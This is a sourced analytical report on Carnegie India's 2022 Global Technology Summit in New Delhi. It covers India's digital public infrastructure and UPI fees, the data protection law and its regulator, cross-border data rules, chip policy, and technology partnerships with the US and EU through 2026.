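# Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit 2022 in New Delhi

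## The summit, its organisers and its programme

The Global Technology Summit (GTS) is an annual conference on technology and foreign policy. Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, hosts it with India's foreign ministry, the Ministry of External Affairs. The seventh edition took place in New Delhi and online from 29 November to 1 December 2022, under the theme "Geopolitics of Technology". Much of the programme covered digital identity, payments, data, chips and India's plans for the G20, the forum of the world's large economies, while a small part covered artificial intelligence.

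India assumed the G20 presidency on 1 December, the summit's last day, and planned to host more than 200 meetings during its year in the role, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Annual Report 2022*. Much of the conference prepared for that year. The Indian government had released a draft data protection bill for public consultation on 18 November, so the text was less than two weeks old when participants discussed it in Delhi. In October the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, which made chip supply as much an issue of alliances as of industry. The war in Ukraine was in its tenth month, and Russian banks had been cut off from SWIFT, the messaging network behind most international bank transfers.

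### A think tank and a foreign ministry

Carnegie India opened in April 2016 as the sixth international centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute based in Washington. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Launch of Carnegie India* (2016), Indian experts lead and staff the centre, and a committee of Indian and international donors backed its creation. It runs three research programmes, on technology and society, political economy, and security. The first summit took place in 2016, and the tenth, with the same two hosts, in December 2026.

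Carnegie India has had support in government from the beginning. Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Carnegie's president and trustees and welcomed the project. S. Jaishankar, then foreign secretary (India's most senior career diplomat), spoke at the launch. By 2022 he was foreign minister, and he opened the summit in a conversation moderated by C. Raja Mohan, Carnegie India's former and founding director. Sunil Bharti Mittal, a telecoms businessman who spoke on a panel later that day, was on the Carnegie Endowment's board when the centre opened.

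The summit fits the work of India's Ministry of External Affairs, which set up a New, Emerging and Strategic Technologies (NEST) division in 2020. According to the ministry's *Brief about the NEST Division*, the division's tasks include coordinating Indian positions in international negotiations over technology rules and assessing what new technologies mean for foreign policy and national security. At the 2020 summit Jaishankar called technology "very much a core part of diplomacy". He added that the event differed in its subjects, and somewhat in its audience, from others the ministry ran with its partners (Embassy of India, Manila, *EAM's remarks at the Global Technology Summit*).

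The ministry has a similar arrangement with the Observer Research Foundation, another Delhi think tank. Together they host the Raisina Dialogue, a larger conference on geopolitics, according to the foundation's *Impassioned • Impatient • Imperilled* (2022). The foundation (2023) credited the foreign secretary and Sumit Seth, the ministry's head of policy planning, as curators of the 2023 Dialogue alongside its own leaders. Seth was also on a panel at the 2022 technology summit, but the summit's programme has no such credit, and it is unclear how far the ministry shaped the sessions or chose the speakers.

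The Indian government, which co-hosted the summit, helped publicise it through its missions abroad, including those in Pretoria and Budapest. Carnegie India describes the summit as its own flagship event in *Global Technology Summit*, while the government describes it as India's, as in *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022), a press release from the High Commission of India, Canberra.

I would not quite call this a government conference, nor an academic one.

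The government partly owns the summit at which its ministers speak, and critics of Indian policy speak there as the ministry's guests. One panel description still warned that India's public digital systems might crowd out private initiative, and some participants in a private session attacked the draft data bill. But the programme as a whole leans towards presenting Indian systems to foreigners, and anyone using it as evidence of what Indian experts think should allow for that.

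The state government of Karnataka and technology organisations in India supported the 2022 edition, according to Asianet Newsable's *Carnegie India Global Technology Summit to kick off on November 29* (2022). In an exchange about research rather than the summit, The Wire raised questions about Carnegie's corporate donors, pointing to the arms maker Lockheed Martin, which appears in the Endowment's 2016 annual report. Carnegie India replied that its scholars never submit work to donors for review or approval.

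### The vocabulary of the first day

The programme freely uses terms specific to Indian digital policy. *Digital public infrastructure* (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which governments and companies build services. *India Stack* is India's own set of these systems. It includes *Aadhaar*, the national identity system, which ties a number to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. A bank can use Aadhaar to check who a new customer is without a visit or a photocopy. India Stack also includes the *Unified Payments Interface* (UPI), which moves money within seconds, usually by phone, between accounts at different banks, such as a customer's and a shopkeeper's.

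*Digital public goods* (DPGs) differ from digital public infrastructure, though the two terms are often used together. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, an international body, applies the term to open-source software and to open data, AI models, standards and content, provided they respect privacy law, do no harm and serve the UN's development goals. *Global Technology Summit 2022 Action Points* (Sharma, Rai and colleagues, 2023) gives this definition and the example of the Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP), software from Bangalore for building a national identity system. Its makers have worked with Morocco, the Philippines and Togo. The open code is a public good because other countries can take and adapt it, while a country's working identity system is infrastructure.

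### Three days, in public and behind closed doors

The summit met at the Oberoi hotel in New Delhi, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022), and streamed its public sessions for free. The day before it opened, the government expected more than 100 speakers and over 50 sessions, and had counted more than 5,000 registrations. These figures predate the summit, and some people who registered for the stream may not have watched it.

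Each day had a sub-theme. The table lists the public sessions from the final programme, Carnegie India's *2022 Global Technology Summit* (2022), and the private sessions from an early draft agenda, Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit* (2022).

| Day | Sub-theme | Public sessions included | Closed-door discussions in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November | India's Digital Way: The Road to G20 | Digital identity, health systems, cross-border payments, India Stack, cyber-resilience | Payment systems; semiconductors |
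| 30 November | Navigating Partnerships and Alliances for the Future | Space companies, start-ups, EU–India trade and technology, quantum technology, chips, responsible AI | Central bank digital currencies; digital health |
| 1 December | Fragmentation and Its Effects | Data localisation (rules that keep data inside a country), the war in Ukraine, net zero, biosecurity, financial inclusion | Biotechnology; privacy |

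The third day originally had a more hopeful title, "An Avoidable Fragmentation", which appears in the 2 November announcement, *Global Technology Summit 2022* (Embassy of India, Lima, 2022).

Public sessions were short. In the draft programme, the first day ran from 9:45 a.m. until after 8:30 p.m., and most panels had 40 to 55 minutes for a moderator and four or more speakers. Each person therefore had about ten minutes, which is enough time to state a position but hardly enough to defend it.

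The closed-door discussions were by invitation and ran longer, at 90 minutes or two hours in the draft programme. Participants included officials from the Reserve Bank of India, the electronics ministry and the National Security Council, officials from the United States, Britain, Togo, Mexico, Sri Lanka and the EU, and staff of the International Monetary Fund and SWIFT. More than forty experts attended the session on payments. The Indian office of the Gates Foundation helped to organise sessions on health, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, helped with biotechnology.

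Sharma and colleagues, all Carnegie India scholars, published a summary of seven such discussions in March 2023. It attributes points to "some experts" or to an unnamed senior official. It records which arguments came up, but not who made them and seldom how many people agreed.

The draft listed only six closed-door sessions. The organisers later added a seventh, on using digital public goods to improve access to welfare. The privacy session also seems to have changed. The draft described a general discussion of privacy in digital systems and included a note that India had no data privacy framework yet, but the summary describes a discussion of the new bill. The organisers most likely changed the topic because the bill was released in mid-November.

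### Who spoke

Jaishankar was the leading Indian speaker. He opened the summit and returned on the last day to talk with Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment about *Grasping Greatness*, a book launched at the summit. Two of his junior ministers, Meenakshi Lekhi and Rajkumar Ranjan Singh, also gave addresses. Officials at the summit included Amitabh Kant, India's G20 "sherpa", or chief negotiator; Harsh Vardhan Shringla, who coordinated India's G20 presidency; and Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser.

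Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, and its digital secretary, Michelle Donelan, came to the summit. The programme also lists ministers from Singapore (Josephine Teo), Japan (Sanae Takaichi) and Nigeria (Isa Ali Ibrahim Pantami), and Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the White House's National Security Council, had a conversation with Carnegie India's director, Rudra Chaudhuri.

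Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who ran global affairs at Meta at the time, was the best-known company speaker. Intel, Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce each had speakers on several panels. The researchers included the chip industry historian Chris Miller of Tufts University, Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and many from Carnegie. No listed speaker came from a Chinese or Russian institution, although China and Russia had caused much of the "fragmentation" on the agenda.

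It is hard to establish how many of these people attended in person. The final programme lists video messages from Melinda French Gates, Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, who was Aadhaar's first chairman, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. It marks two sessions as virtual, one between the Indian and Brazilian sherpas and one on cancer care with the physician and author Siddhartha Mukherjee. The draft programme also lists Vestager, Teo and Takaichi as speaking online, but the final version does not indicate whether they did.

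### From the draft to the final programme

The draft programme dates from about 4 November, and many of its names are marked "TBC", to be confirmed. It includes a keynote and a conversation on the first morning with Rajeev Chandrasekhar, minister of state for electronics and information technology, both unconfirmed. The final programme omits both, along with the unconfirmed slots for the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for electronics and information technology.

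Every Indian minister in the final programme held a post in the foreign ministry, so ministerial statements about Indian technology policy in the public sessions came from that ministry. The electronics ministry, which had written the draft data bill, was represented only by officials.

The foreign guests also changed after the draft programme. The draft had an unnamed American official sharing a session with an unnamed Indian one. The later listing gave the American's place to Chhabra, with Chaudhuri as the only other participant. It also added the two British ministers and no longer included Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary.

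### What remains on record

For most panels, the written record consists of a title, a paragraph describing the planned discussion and a list of scheduled participants, with no account of what anyone said.

Jaishankar's opening is the best documented part of the summit, with reports by ThePrint (2022) and the news agency ANI, in Firstpost's *Global technology summit 2022* (2022). Carnegie India also streamed the public sessions on YouTube, and recordings went online. This online material can fill gaps in the programme. For example, the final version names no moderator for the opening conversation, but Carnegie India's live-stream post, reproduced by South Asia Times (2022), lists Raja Mohan as chairing the conversation with Jaishankar. The only source for the closed-door discussions is the organisers' summary, written three months later.

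## The Indian government's position on technology and public digital systems

Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, argued at the summit that technology is political, so India must choose its technology partners carefully. He and Amitabh Kant, India's G20 sherpa, also argued that India's public digital systems could help poorer countries, and that India should use the G20 to offer them. The two arguments are slightly in tension, because a country that accepts the first has reason to be wary of India's offer too.

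### Jaishankar's opening argument

No transcript of Jaishankar's 2022 session has been found, although the ministry published one of his session at the 2020 edition, available from the Embassy of India, Manila. His 2022 remarks are known from news reports and from a six-point summary of his and Carnegie India's social media posts, reproduced in South Asia Times' *Technology is not agnostic* (2022). The draft programme gave him ten minutes for an address and 35 for a conversation with C. Raja Mohan. Reporters mostly combined the two, so it is hard to tell his prepared remarks from his answers.

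He began by saying that leaps in technology have led, after a delay, to leaps in politics, and gave nuclear technology, the internet, space and AI as examples. Governments have built their national security around such technologies. He concluded that technology is no more neutral than economics, and that India cannot be "agnostic" about it. On this view, a government buying telecoms equipment should consider who made it as well as its price.

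His main example was data. He said that over the previous two years Indians had woken up to the questions of where their data is stored, who processes it and what they do with it. ThePrint quoted him linking this to India's action against certain apps in 2020, which he called a matter of national security rather than business. He did not name China, but India had banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps that year after a deadly border clash between the two countries' armies.

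He then said, according to ANI, that the real choice on globalisation is between "collaborative globalization" and a model that lets a few players dominate, rather than between supporting and opposing it. None of the reports includes an explanation from him of whether these players are states or companies. India needs other suppliers if the worry is Chinese control of supply chains, but regulation or public alternatives if it is the power of American platforms.

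The "Westphalian model", named after the European peace treaties of 1648, treats states as equals whose domestic arrangements are their own business. Jaishankar said that the era of this model was over because technology now reaches so far into other societies that "it does matter what happens inside the black box". An Indian whose data sits on a foreign server depends on that country's laws and on whether its government obeys them. Jaishankar expected to hear more about "trusted geographies", places a country is willing to trust with its data.

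The six-point summary extends the argument to industry. Covid, conflict and climate change had challenged the "Nagoya model" of supply chains, presumably a reference to just-in-time production at Toyota, which is based near Nagoya. Civilian and military technology had become harder to separate, so more technologies now counted as strategic. India would have to build "deep strengths" of its own. Its key partners would be those that gave it access, collaborated with it and provided markets, and it would share data only with those that kept the data secure.

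The argument is weakest at this last step. It holds that what happens inside other states matters, but access, collaboration and markets are things a partner gives India, and an authoritarian government could offer all three. Only the data security condition concerns how a partner governs itself at all. The principle would also entitle other countries to examine what happens inside India, including the Indian state's access to personal data, a point of dispute over the draft data protection bill.

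### The offer to other countries

Jaishankar began his constructive case with welfare, saying that India had disproved the idea that social security is a privilege of wealthy societies, according to *Technology No Longer Agnostic, Has Strong Political Connotation* (2022), a news agency report carried by Swarajya. He cited free grain for 800 million people and direct payments to 450 million. He said ministers from Africa and Latin America had shown interest in India's digital delivery platforms, and that India wanted to take to the "global south" what it had done at home. The figures show how many people Indian welfare reaches, but not how much of that is due to digital systems, since India was distributing subsidised grain on a vast scale long before Aadhaar.

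Kant made an economic case for digital public infrastructure (DPI), according to NDTV's *India To Promote Digital Public Infrastructure*. He said almost 70 countries faced a debt crisis, 200 million people had fallen below the poverty line and 100 million had lost their jobs during the pandemic. He saw this as an opportunity for India, which would work with other G20 countries to promote DPI. He said this would widen access to finance, make public services more efficient and improve women's prospects, and he called India's model the best in the world. Sunil Bharti Mittal, on the same panel, spoke more modestly of using the G20 to bring some harmony and to deal with poverty and hunger.

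UPI was the clearest example of what India had to offer. Normally the bank that holds a customer's money also provides the app for spending it. UPI separates the two jobs, so customers can pay from their bank accounts through another company's app. In ThePrint's *UPI redefining digital economy but govt coercion can stifle innovation*, Suyash Rai, a Carnegie India scholar who moderated a panel on these systems, called this separation a major innovation. It allowed companies to specialise in payments without becoming banks.

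One panellist, Steven Haley, published his own account. He works for Mojaloop, a foundation that promotes open-source payment software, so he had a stake in the subject. He wrote that free payments had enabled many millions of tiny businesses to accept digital money, and that their payment histories then helped them get loans. He also repeated a claim that India had done in seven or eight years what would normally take 46 or 47, but did not explain how those figures were calculated.

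Haley's main lesson from the summit was about sovereignty. He wrote that a nation cannot rely on another for identity or payments. This applies Jaishankar's argument to the countries that would adopt India's systems. Open-source software is a fair answer, since a country that runs its own copy of the code can change it without India's permission. It is a weaker answer for links to UPI itself, which an Indian company owns and operates. At a later edition of the summit, most speakers on a panel about adopting DPI urged caution over sovereignty and security, according to ThePrint's *Concerns about sovereignty, security dominate conversation on digital public infra*.

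### Payments and identity behind closed doors

The private discussions covered practical problems in more depth. Experts in the payments session compared instant payment systems around the world. Almost all of these systems let providers charge fees, even where the authorities regulate the price. Sharma and colleagues write in their summary that commercial viability is crucial in the long run. They do not apply this point to India, which had banned all fees on UPI payments.

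International payments were harder because they usually pass through a chain of banks, which adds cost and delay. Two countries can shorten the chain by linking their payment systems directly, as India and Singapore had begun to do with UPI and PayNow. But they also need to supervise the companies involved, apply money-laundering checks consistently and perhaps change their data rules. Limited opening hours are another obstacle. Across 82 jurisdictions, the systems that banks use to settle large payments with each other are open for an average of about eleven hours a day. Because each link requires regulators to negotiate, India cannot export UPI as it might export software.

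The session on digital public goods focused on MOSIP, the open-source identity platform, whose makers helped organise the session. MOSIP won philanthropic funding once it could show that foreign governments were interested. Other open-source programmes had "burnt out" for lack of money.

MOSIP's work with foreign governments had also shown that a country using free code can still depend on suppliers to install and maintain the system, and can be tied for years to a company that does this badly. The summary recommends choosing commercial partners with a proven record instead of inviting bids. This solution is doubtful because open bidding is one of the main protections against officials who favour a supplier, and preferring established companies makes it harder for local newcomers to build the expertise that participants in the same discussion wanted to encourage.

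### How the offer fared

The offer did well diplomatically. After India's G20 presidency, Kant said the group had accepted a definition and framework for DPI, according to an agency report carried by ThePrint. In a September 2025 document, PIB, the government's press office, celebrated UPI's spread abroad, including the completed link with PayNow.

*Ten Years of UPI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls UPI's expansion abroad "slow at best" and blames limited capacity and interoperability, much the same obstacles that the experts had listed in Delhi. CSIS also questions the benefits within India, where a cashless economy may leave out women in families with only one phone, the opposite of what Kant promised. Fraud is also common. In a May 2024 survey, 57% of Indians believed that friends or family had fallen victim to an online payment scam.

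### Builder and regulator

The organisers raised the main domestic objections in their description of a panel on India's public digital systems. They mentioned the risk of crowding out private initiative and the problems of regulating the systems and paying for their upkeep. In the draft programme, they also asked which roles suit the government and which suit companies. Suyash Rai, the panel's moderator, gave his own answers in the article in ThePrint, part of a series tied to the summit.

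Rai objected to the government's use of force to promote UPI, not to the invention itself. A 2019 change in the law banned fees on UPI payments and required businesses with annual sales above 500 million rupees (about $6 million) to accept them, with a daily penalty for non-compliance. He wrote that the government never gave specific reasons and that UPI had been growing well without such measures. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, had done better without comparable coercion.

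Rai also objected to monopoly. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a company owned by banks and payment firms, operates UPI and sets the rules for joining it. The central bank had not authorised any other organisation of this kind, and the ban on fees meant that a rival would earn little. Rai wanted the state to be neutral between providers and "let the market pick the winner".

In India, the roles of builder and regulator are formally separate. NPCI runs UPI, the central bank supervises it, and the government sets the policy on price. Elsewhere, central banks do both. Some own and operate their countries' payment systems, as the closed-door summary notes, and Brazil's central bank launched Pix. Brazil required the larger banks to join but let payment companies charge merchants. Their fees average between 0.22% and 0.33%, according to Mukherjee (2026), in *India's UPI needs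 reform, not US pressure*. Brazil's experience suggests that a state can combine the two roles. India's difficulty came from setting the price at zero while licensing only one operator.

Defenders of the Indian model reply that open standards leave plenty of room for companies. Kant made this case at a G20 meeting, where he put open standards and interoperability at the centre of the model (*India's digital public infrastructure can help developing world, says Amitabh Kant*). The reply is a good one for apps. Private companies carry most UPI payments, so the state has hardly crowded them out.

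Two consultants at Koan Advisory Group, writing later in ThePrint, saw no path for a company that wants to compete with NPCI itself until the central bank issues guidelines. Open standards have not prevented concentration among the apps either. Mukherjee puts the combined share of PhonePe, which Walmart owns, and Google Pay at 80% of transactions, and adds that the two have gained valuable data on what Indians spend. Jaishankar had asked who harvests India's data, and two American companies harvest it for much of the country's everyday shopping.

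### Who pays for free payments

The warning about commercial viability proved correct. By July 2026, UPI handled 23.66 billion transactions a month, worth about 30 trillion rupees. Vinod Rai (2026) explained in *Free or Fee-Based UPI?* that banks, payment companies and taxpayers were covering the cost. Rai, a former national auditor, no longer argued for keeping everything free, but he still thought the ban on fees had been right at the start because even a small charge might have kept street vendors on cash. Suyash Rai's comparison with Brazil weakens that argument, though Brazil's Pix system was also free for payments between individuals.

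In September 2026 India gave up the policy. From 15 October, merchants pay 0.4% on UPI payments above 2,000 rupees (about $21), up to a maximum of 300 rupees. Small merchants who take up to 100,000 rupees a month through UPI's QR codes are exempt, according to Mondal's *Centre sets 0.4% fee on UPI merchant payments above Rs 2,000* (2026). Payments between individuals stay free. Rediff's *New UPI Charges* (2026) reported that the government's subsidy had not covered operating costs. Payments above 2,000 rupees make up only about 4% of payments to merchants but 67% of their value, according to figures cited by Vinod Rai, so charging only these can still raise a good deal of money.

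The roles are so blurred that news reports differ on who set the new fee. Mondal attributes it to the government, while Business Standard's *NPCI sets 0.4% fee on UPI merchant payments above ₹2,000* (2026) attributes it to NPCI, the operator. The fee gives NPCI's potential rivals a reason to enter the market, but they would still need a licence.

### The choice of voices

Published criticism of the 2022 line-up is hard to find. The closest is *India's race of technology and digitisation*, a discussion paper from O.P. Jindal Global University in which Polcumpally (2022) examined selected sessions of an earlier summit to learn how India's "political, and business elite" thinks. The university's repository received the paper in April 2022, more than seven months before the seventh summit opened.

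His description of the speakers would also fit the 2022 panel on public digital systems. Its four speakers came from the foreign ministry, Microsoft, the government-backed e-commerce network ONDC, and iSPIRT, a technology group that helped design India Stack. The panel included no shopkeeper, consumer group or competing payment network, and the sharpest critic of the policy there was the moderator.

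## Disputes over data, privacy law and chip supply

On the first morning, Jaishankar urged Indians to think about where their data goes and who handles it there. Two days later, Singapore's minister for communications and information, Josephine Teo, told the same conference that countries lose by restricting data too tightly. India had to take a position because its draft data protection bill needed a rule on sending data abroad. Participants also argued in private about who should enforce the bill. India could not build a chip industry without foreign companies and governments, so it also had to decide how far to depend on them.

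### Should data cross borders freely?

Teo (2022), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Global Technology Summit*, called the common comparison of data to oil flawed because data does not run out. Several organisations can use the same data at once, and each new use can create more value. She accepted that breaches and scams can devastate their victims, and that each country will strike its own balance. But she thought safeguards could travel with the data, and described several that Singapore was promoting.

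Model contractual clauses are ready-made terms for a contract between the company that sends data abroad and the company that receives it. The recipient takes on specific duties to protect the data, and a small business avoids the cost of drafting and negotiating its own terms. Under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, an approved body certifies companies by checking their privacy practices against a standard that several governments accept.

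Privacy-enhancing technologies let companies learn from data without exposing it. Teo's example was a bank that uses data from its operations worldwide to build an AI model that detects fraud. A bank can do this by training a model in each country on local records, then combining the models without moving the records.

One argument for keeping data at home is that a contract binds the foreign company that receives the data but not that country's government. The EU's highest court made this point in 2020, when it struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The court left standard contract clauses in place but told companies to check whether they work in the destination country. A government may also want its own regulators to reach records without asking a foreign court. For this reason, India's central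 bank has required payment companies to store their payment data in India since 2018.

Localisation is a poor remedy for foreign surveillance, though. American law can compel an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in Mumbai. Storing data in India also makes it easier for the Indian state to obtain, which doesn't help Indians who fear that state more than a foreign one. Teo's case is strongest on privacy-enhancing technologies, because sensitive records may never have to leave the country. These technologies suit work like fraud detection, where a company needs to find patterns rather than identify people. They are much less useful for email services and social networks, which have to handle the messages themselves.

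Singapore also has an interest in open data flows because it is a small country that hosts the regional offices and data centres of many foreign companies. It would lose business if its neighbours closed their borders to data.

The organisers scheduled a separate panel on data localisation for the last day. According to Carnegie India's final programme, the panel would discuss why arguments for localisation persist despite the benefits of free data flows, wording that took those benefits for granted. The speakers came from Meta, the European Commission, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the Indian law firm Trilegal. The panel had no Indian official to defend localisation, although India had proposed it in earlier bills. No published account of the discussion seems to exist.

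Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, moving closer to Teo's position on sending data abroad. The draft bill would have let companies send personal data only to countries that the government had approved, but the Act lets them send it anywhere except to countries that the government restricts. Stricter rules for particular industries, such as the central bank's rule on payments, stay in force.

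The government's November 2025 rules still allow it to require the most important data handlers to keep specified kinds of personal data in India, on the advice of a committee it appoints. A company planning its data centres is therefore free to choose where to put them for now, but has no guarantee that this will last.

### Does privacy law need an independent regulator?

The draft bill was the government's fourth attempt at a data protection law. Earlier versions would have created a data protection authority with wide powers. The 2022 draft replaced it with a board to handle data breaches and consumer complaints. At a closed-door roundtable, lawyers, privacy advocates and people from industry and government disagreed over whether this was enough.

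A few participants objected to the loss of the authority, according to Sharma and colleagues. They argued that data protection would be weaker overall and that no independent body would supervise the government's own use of personal data. India would also be an outlier, since most advanced jurisdictions have such a regulator. Other participants complained that the draft had dropped many of the consumer rights in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

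Defenders of the draft replied that an institution that works in one country may not work in another. India had few court decisions on data protection and few experts in it, so a powerful new regulator would have had little to guide it. Closer supervision would also have cost small businesses proportionately more than large ones. The defenders preferred to start with a basic law that companies could follow and build on it later. They thought the earlier bills had tried to do too much by including rules on localisation and even non-personal data.

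These are decent arguments for a regulator with a narrow job, but not for one that answers to the government. A board that handles only breaches and complaints can still have members whom ministers cannot appoint or drop at will, at no cost to small businesses. The participants seem to have seen this. In the nearest thing to a consensus in the roundtable's summary, most agreed that the proposed board was inadequate and that the bill should secure its independence even if its mandate stayed limited.

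The independence of the people who decide data complaints matters most when the state holds the data. The Indian government runs Aadhaar and pays welfare into hundreds of millions of accounts, so a citizen's complaint may well be against the same government that appoints the people deciding it.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed the bill more warmly in public. According to the Indian news site The Quint, he called it "a clear, cogent piece of legislation" in his conversation with Rudra Chaudhuri. He added that interpreting and applying it could be complicated, and that it left a huge amount of detail to be worked out in execution.

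The bill would regulate Meta in one of its largest markets, and critics thought it was somewhat lenient towards companies that process data, so Meta's praise is weak evidence that the bill protected Meta's users. Meta's reservation about the bill's vagueness is more useful because critics shared it, and when a regulated company and its opponents both find a law unclear, it probably is. Clegg wanted to know what Meta would have to do, while critics suspected that the gaps would leave room for government surveillance.

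Clegg was blunter about a second bill, on telecommunications, which could treat messaging apps as telecoms networks. He told the Economic Times that this was "mixing apples and pears". Meta owns WhatsApp, which has hundreds of millions of users in India.

The 2023 Act kept the board and gave it power to impose fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees (about $30 million at the time). Under the Act, the board is meant to be independent, but the central government appoints the chairperson and members for renewable two-year terms, which gives anyone who wants a second term good reason not to annoy the government. Under the 2025 rules, senior civil servants head the committees that recommend candidates. The Act also lets the government exempt state agencies altogether on grounds such as security and public order. People can appeal the board's decisions to a tribunal, which is a real check on the board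 but does not help against an exempt agency.

The government took the advice to start small but mostly ignored the advice on independence. This may hurt India in negotiations with the EU. EU law requires the European Commission to consider whether a country has an effective independent supervisor before allowing personal data to flow freely there. India's negotiators have a harder case to make with this board than they would with the authority proposed in the earlier bills.

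The rules also gave companies 18 months from November 2025 to meet most of their new duties.

### How closely should India tie itself to partners?

James Cleverly, Britain's foreign secretary, argued for choosing partners by their political values. He spoke by video on the last day, according to *India, UK ideally placed to meet challenges of digital world* (2022), a news agency report in Lokmat Times. He said the previous twenty years had shown that technology causes serious problems without "the right values built in from the start". He added that some people would see every innovation as an opportunity for crime or repression, and he wanted "democracies like ours" to respond together.

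The argument has some force for technologies that are hard to inspect. A buyer can rarely check every line of code in a telecoms network, so it has to trust the supplier. A government would find it harder to secretly misuse a supplier in a country with courts and a free press. But Cleverly did not explain which values he meant or how to test a partner for them. Much of his speech was about business, including Indian students in Britain, investment, and a British technology network in Bengaluru. Jaishankar's conditions for a partner had not included democracy.

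The draft programme gave Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, five minutes for a keynote on the planned EU–India Trade and Technology Council, a forum in which ministers from both sides would coordinate standards, trade and security. It listed two questions for her, on how the council would help the free trade negotiations and on how far regulatory differences might hold it back (Carnegie India). Her answers do not appear in any traceable published account.

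The same is true of the first-day session with Tarun Chhabra of the White House. Its timing suggests he was there because of the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET). Prime Minister Modi and President Biden had launched iCET in Tokyo on 24 May 2022, according to Chaudhuri's *How Washington and New Delhi Can Further Tech Ties*. The two countries' national security councils ran it, and Chhabra worked for the American one. In late 2022 officials were still deciding what iCET should contain, and its first official meeting followed about two months after the summit.

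### What chip experts told the government

In December 2021, India announced subsidies for making, designing, assembling and testing chips. A year later, participants in the summit's closed-door session on chips thought the policy was sound, but investment had fallen short of their hopes. A senior Indian official recalled that India had already tried and failed twice to enter chip manufacturing. The official thought the odds had improved because India's electronics manufacturing had grown into an $80 billion industry that needs chips. The first fabrication plant, or "fab", would still be hard to build, since nobody had tested whether India had the suppliers to support one.

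India's chip subsidies faced competition from similar ones in many other countries. Participants wanted India to work out who would buy its chips before deciding which chips to make. Some suggested starting with mature chips, the older and larger designs used in cars and appliances. Others wanted India to look fifteen to twenty years ahead, to industries such as climate technology. These suggestions conflict, because a chip factory needs customers soon after it opens.

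India's clearest strength was the many Indians who already work in chip design, and participants proposed industry institutes to train more. They also suggested that the government help develop open-source chip design software, which companies would not develop themselves.

A few design firms said that high tariffs made it difficult to import equipment. Someone pointed to Taiwan, whose largest export is semiconductors and whose largest import is integrated circuits. Chips cross borders several times before they reach a customer, so a country that taxes chip imports makes its own exports more expensive. This argument against tariffs conflicted with the language of self-reliance that surrounded chip policy at the time.

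Participants also recommended permanent tax credits for investment, citing the US CHIPS and Science Act. Companies earn a credit for what they build and can claim it without negotiating a grant. But the US credit was a doubtful model for a permanent one because it covered only projects that began construction by the end of 2026.

The boldest idea was to share demand with the EU and India's Quad partners, the United States, Japan and Australia. These economies wanted to buy fewer chips from concentrated sources. If they directed some of their orders to India, an Indian fab would not have to depend on Indian customers alone. The arrangement would also make a plant that must run for decades dependent on the policies of governments that change every few years. The draft programme included the question of whether supply chains would split into Chinese and American spheres, but the summary contains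 no answer.

Some of this advice matches what India did next. In September 2023 the American company Micron began building a plant in Gujarat to assemble and test memory chips. Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024), in *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, credit the Indian government's decisions to extend its subsidies from fabs to assembly and testing plants, exempt the industry's imported inputs and equipment from duty, and settle Micron's future tax treatment. The tax agreement took less than six months, while comparable agreements can take six years.

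China helped too. In May 2023 its internet regulator had accused Micron's products of serious security risks, and the company wanted to diversify.

India's national and state governments covered about 70% of the plant's $2.75 billion cost, and Micron committed up to $825 million. Lam Research, an American maker of chip equipment, had offered to train 60,000 Indian engineers, but Chaudhuri and Bhandari expected only about 2,800 students to benefit in 2024.

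They concluded that iCET was delivering results. They also reported "iCET fatigue" among people who thought it had promised too much, and said congressional staff had asked pointed questions about what India was contributing. Their judgement deserves some caution because both work for Carnegie India and describe themselves as participants of a sort in the initiative.

### The partnerships in 2026

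Under President Trump, the TRUST initiative has replaced iCET and covers much the same technologies. In September 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, launched a TRUST Fellowship, which pays young American researchers to spend 12 months on joint projects with Indian institutions (Prokerala's *US Ambassador Sergio Gor launches TRUST Fellowship for collaboration on critical technologies* (2026)). The fellowship is useful, but it is a much smaller undertaking than building a chip plant.

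Washington's larger project is Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. India was among 35 nations in the group by June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that India had "the potential to be a comprehensive partner", a friendly description of a partnership still to come (Prokerala, *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026)). When Helberg met the head of India's electronics ministry that month, India again offered its engineers, hoping to become a key supplier of skilled chip workers (*India-US Tech Cooperation* (2026)).

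India's council with the EU has moved slowly. The two sides formally set it up in February 2023, according to the European Commission's *EU-India* (2023), and ministers met that May. Their second meeting was not until 28 February 2025 (EEAS's *Joint statement on the second meeting* (2025)). Shortly before it, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warned in *Collaborate to innovate* that such meetings risked being "largely performative" and said the EU-India council had produced nothing substantial on technology.

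The third meeting took place in Brussels on 15 July 2026, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The two sides agreed to open formal negotiations on India's association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and to finish upgrading the council by the end of the year (1848's *EU and India strengthen strategic partnership with third Trade and Technology Council*). These are mostly plans for later agreements, so the criticism still has some force. The free trade agreement, which has its own negotiators, is a much bigger result. As of November, the two sides planned to sign it in December, according to The New Indian Express' *India, EU resolve to boost tech and investment ties* (2026).

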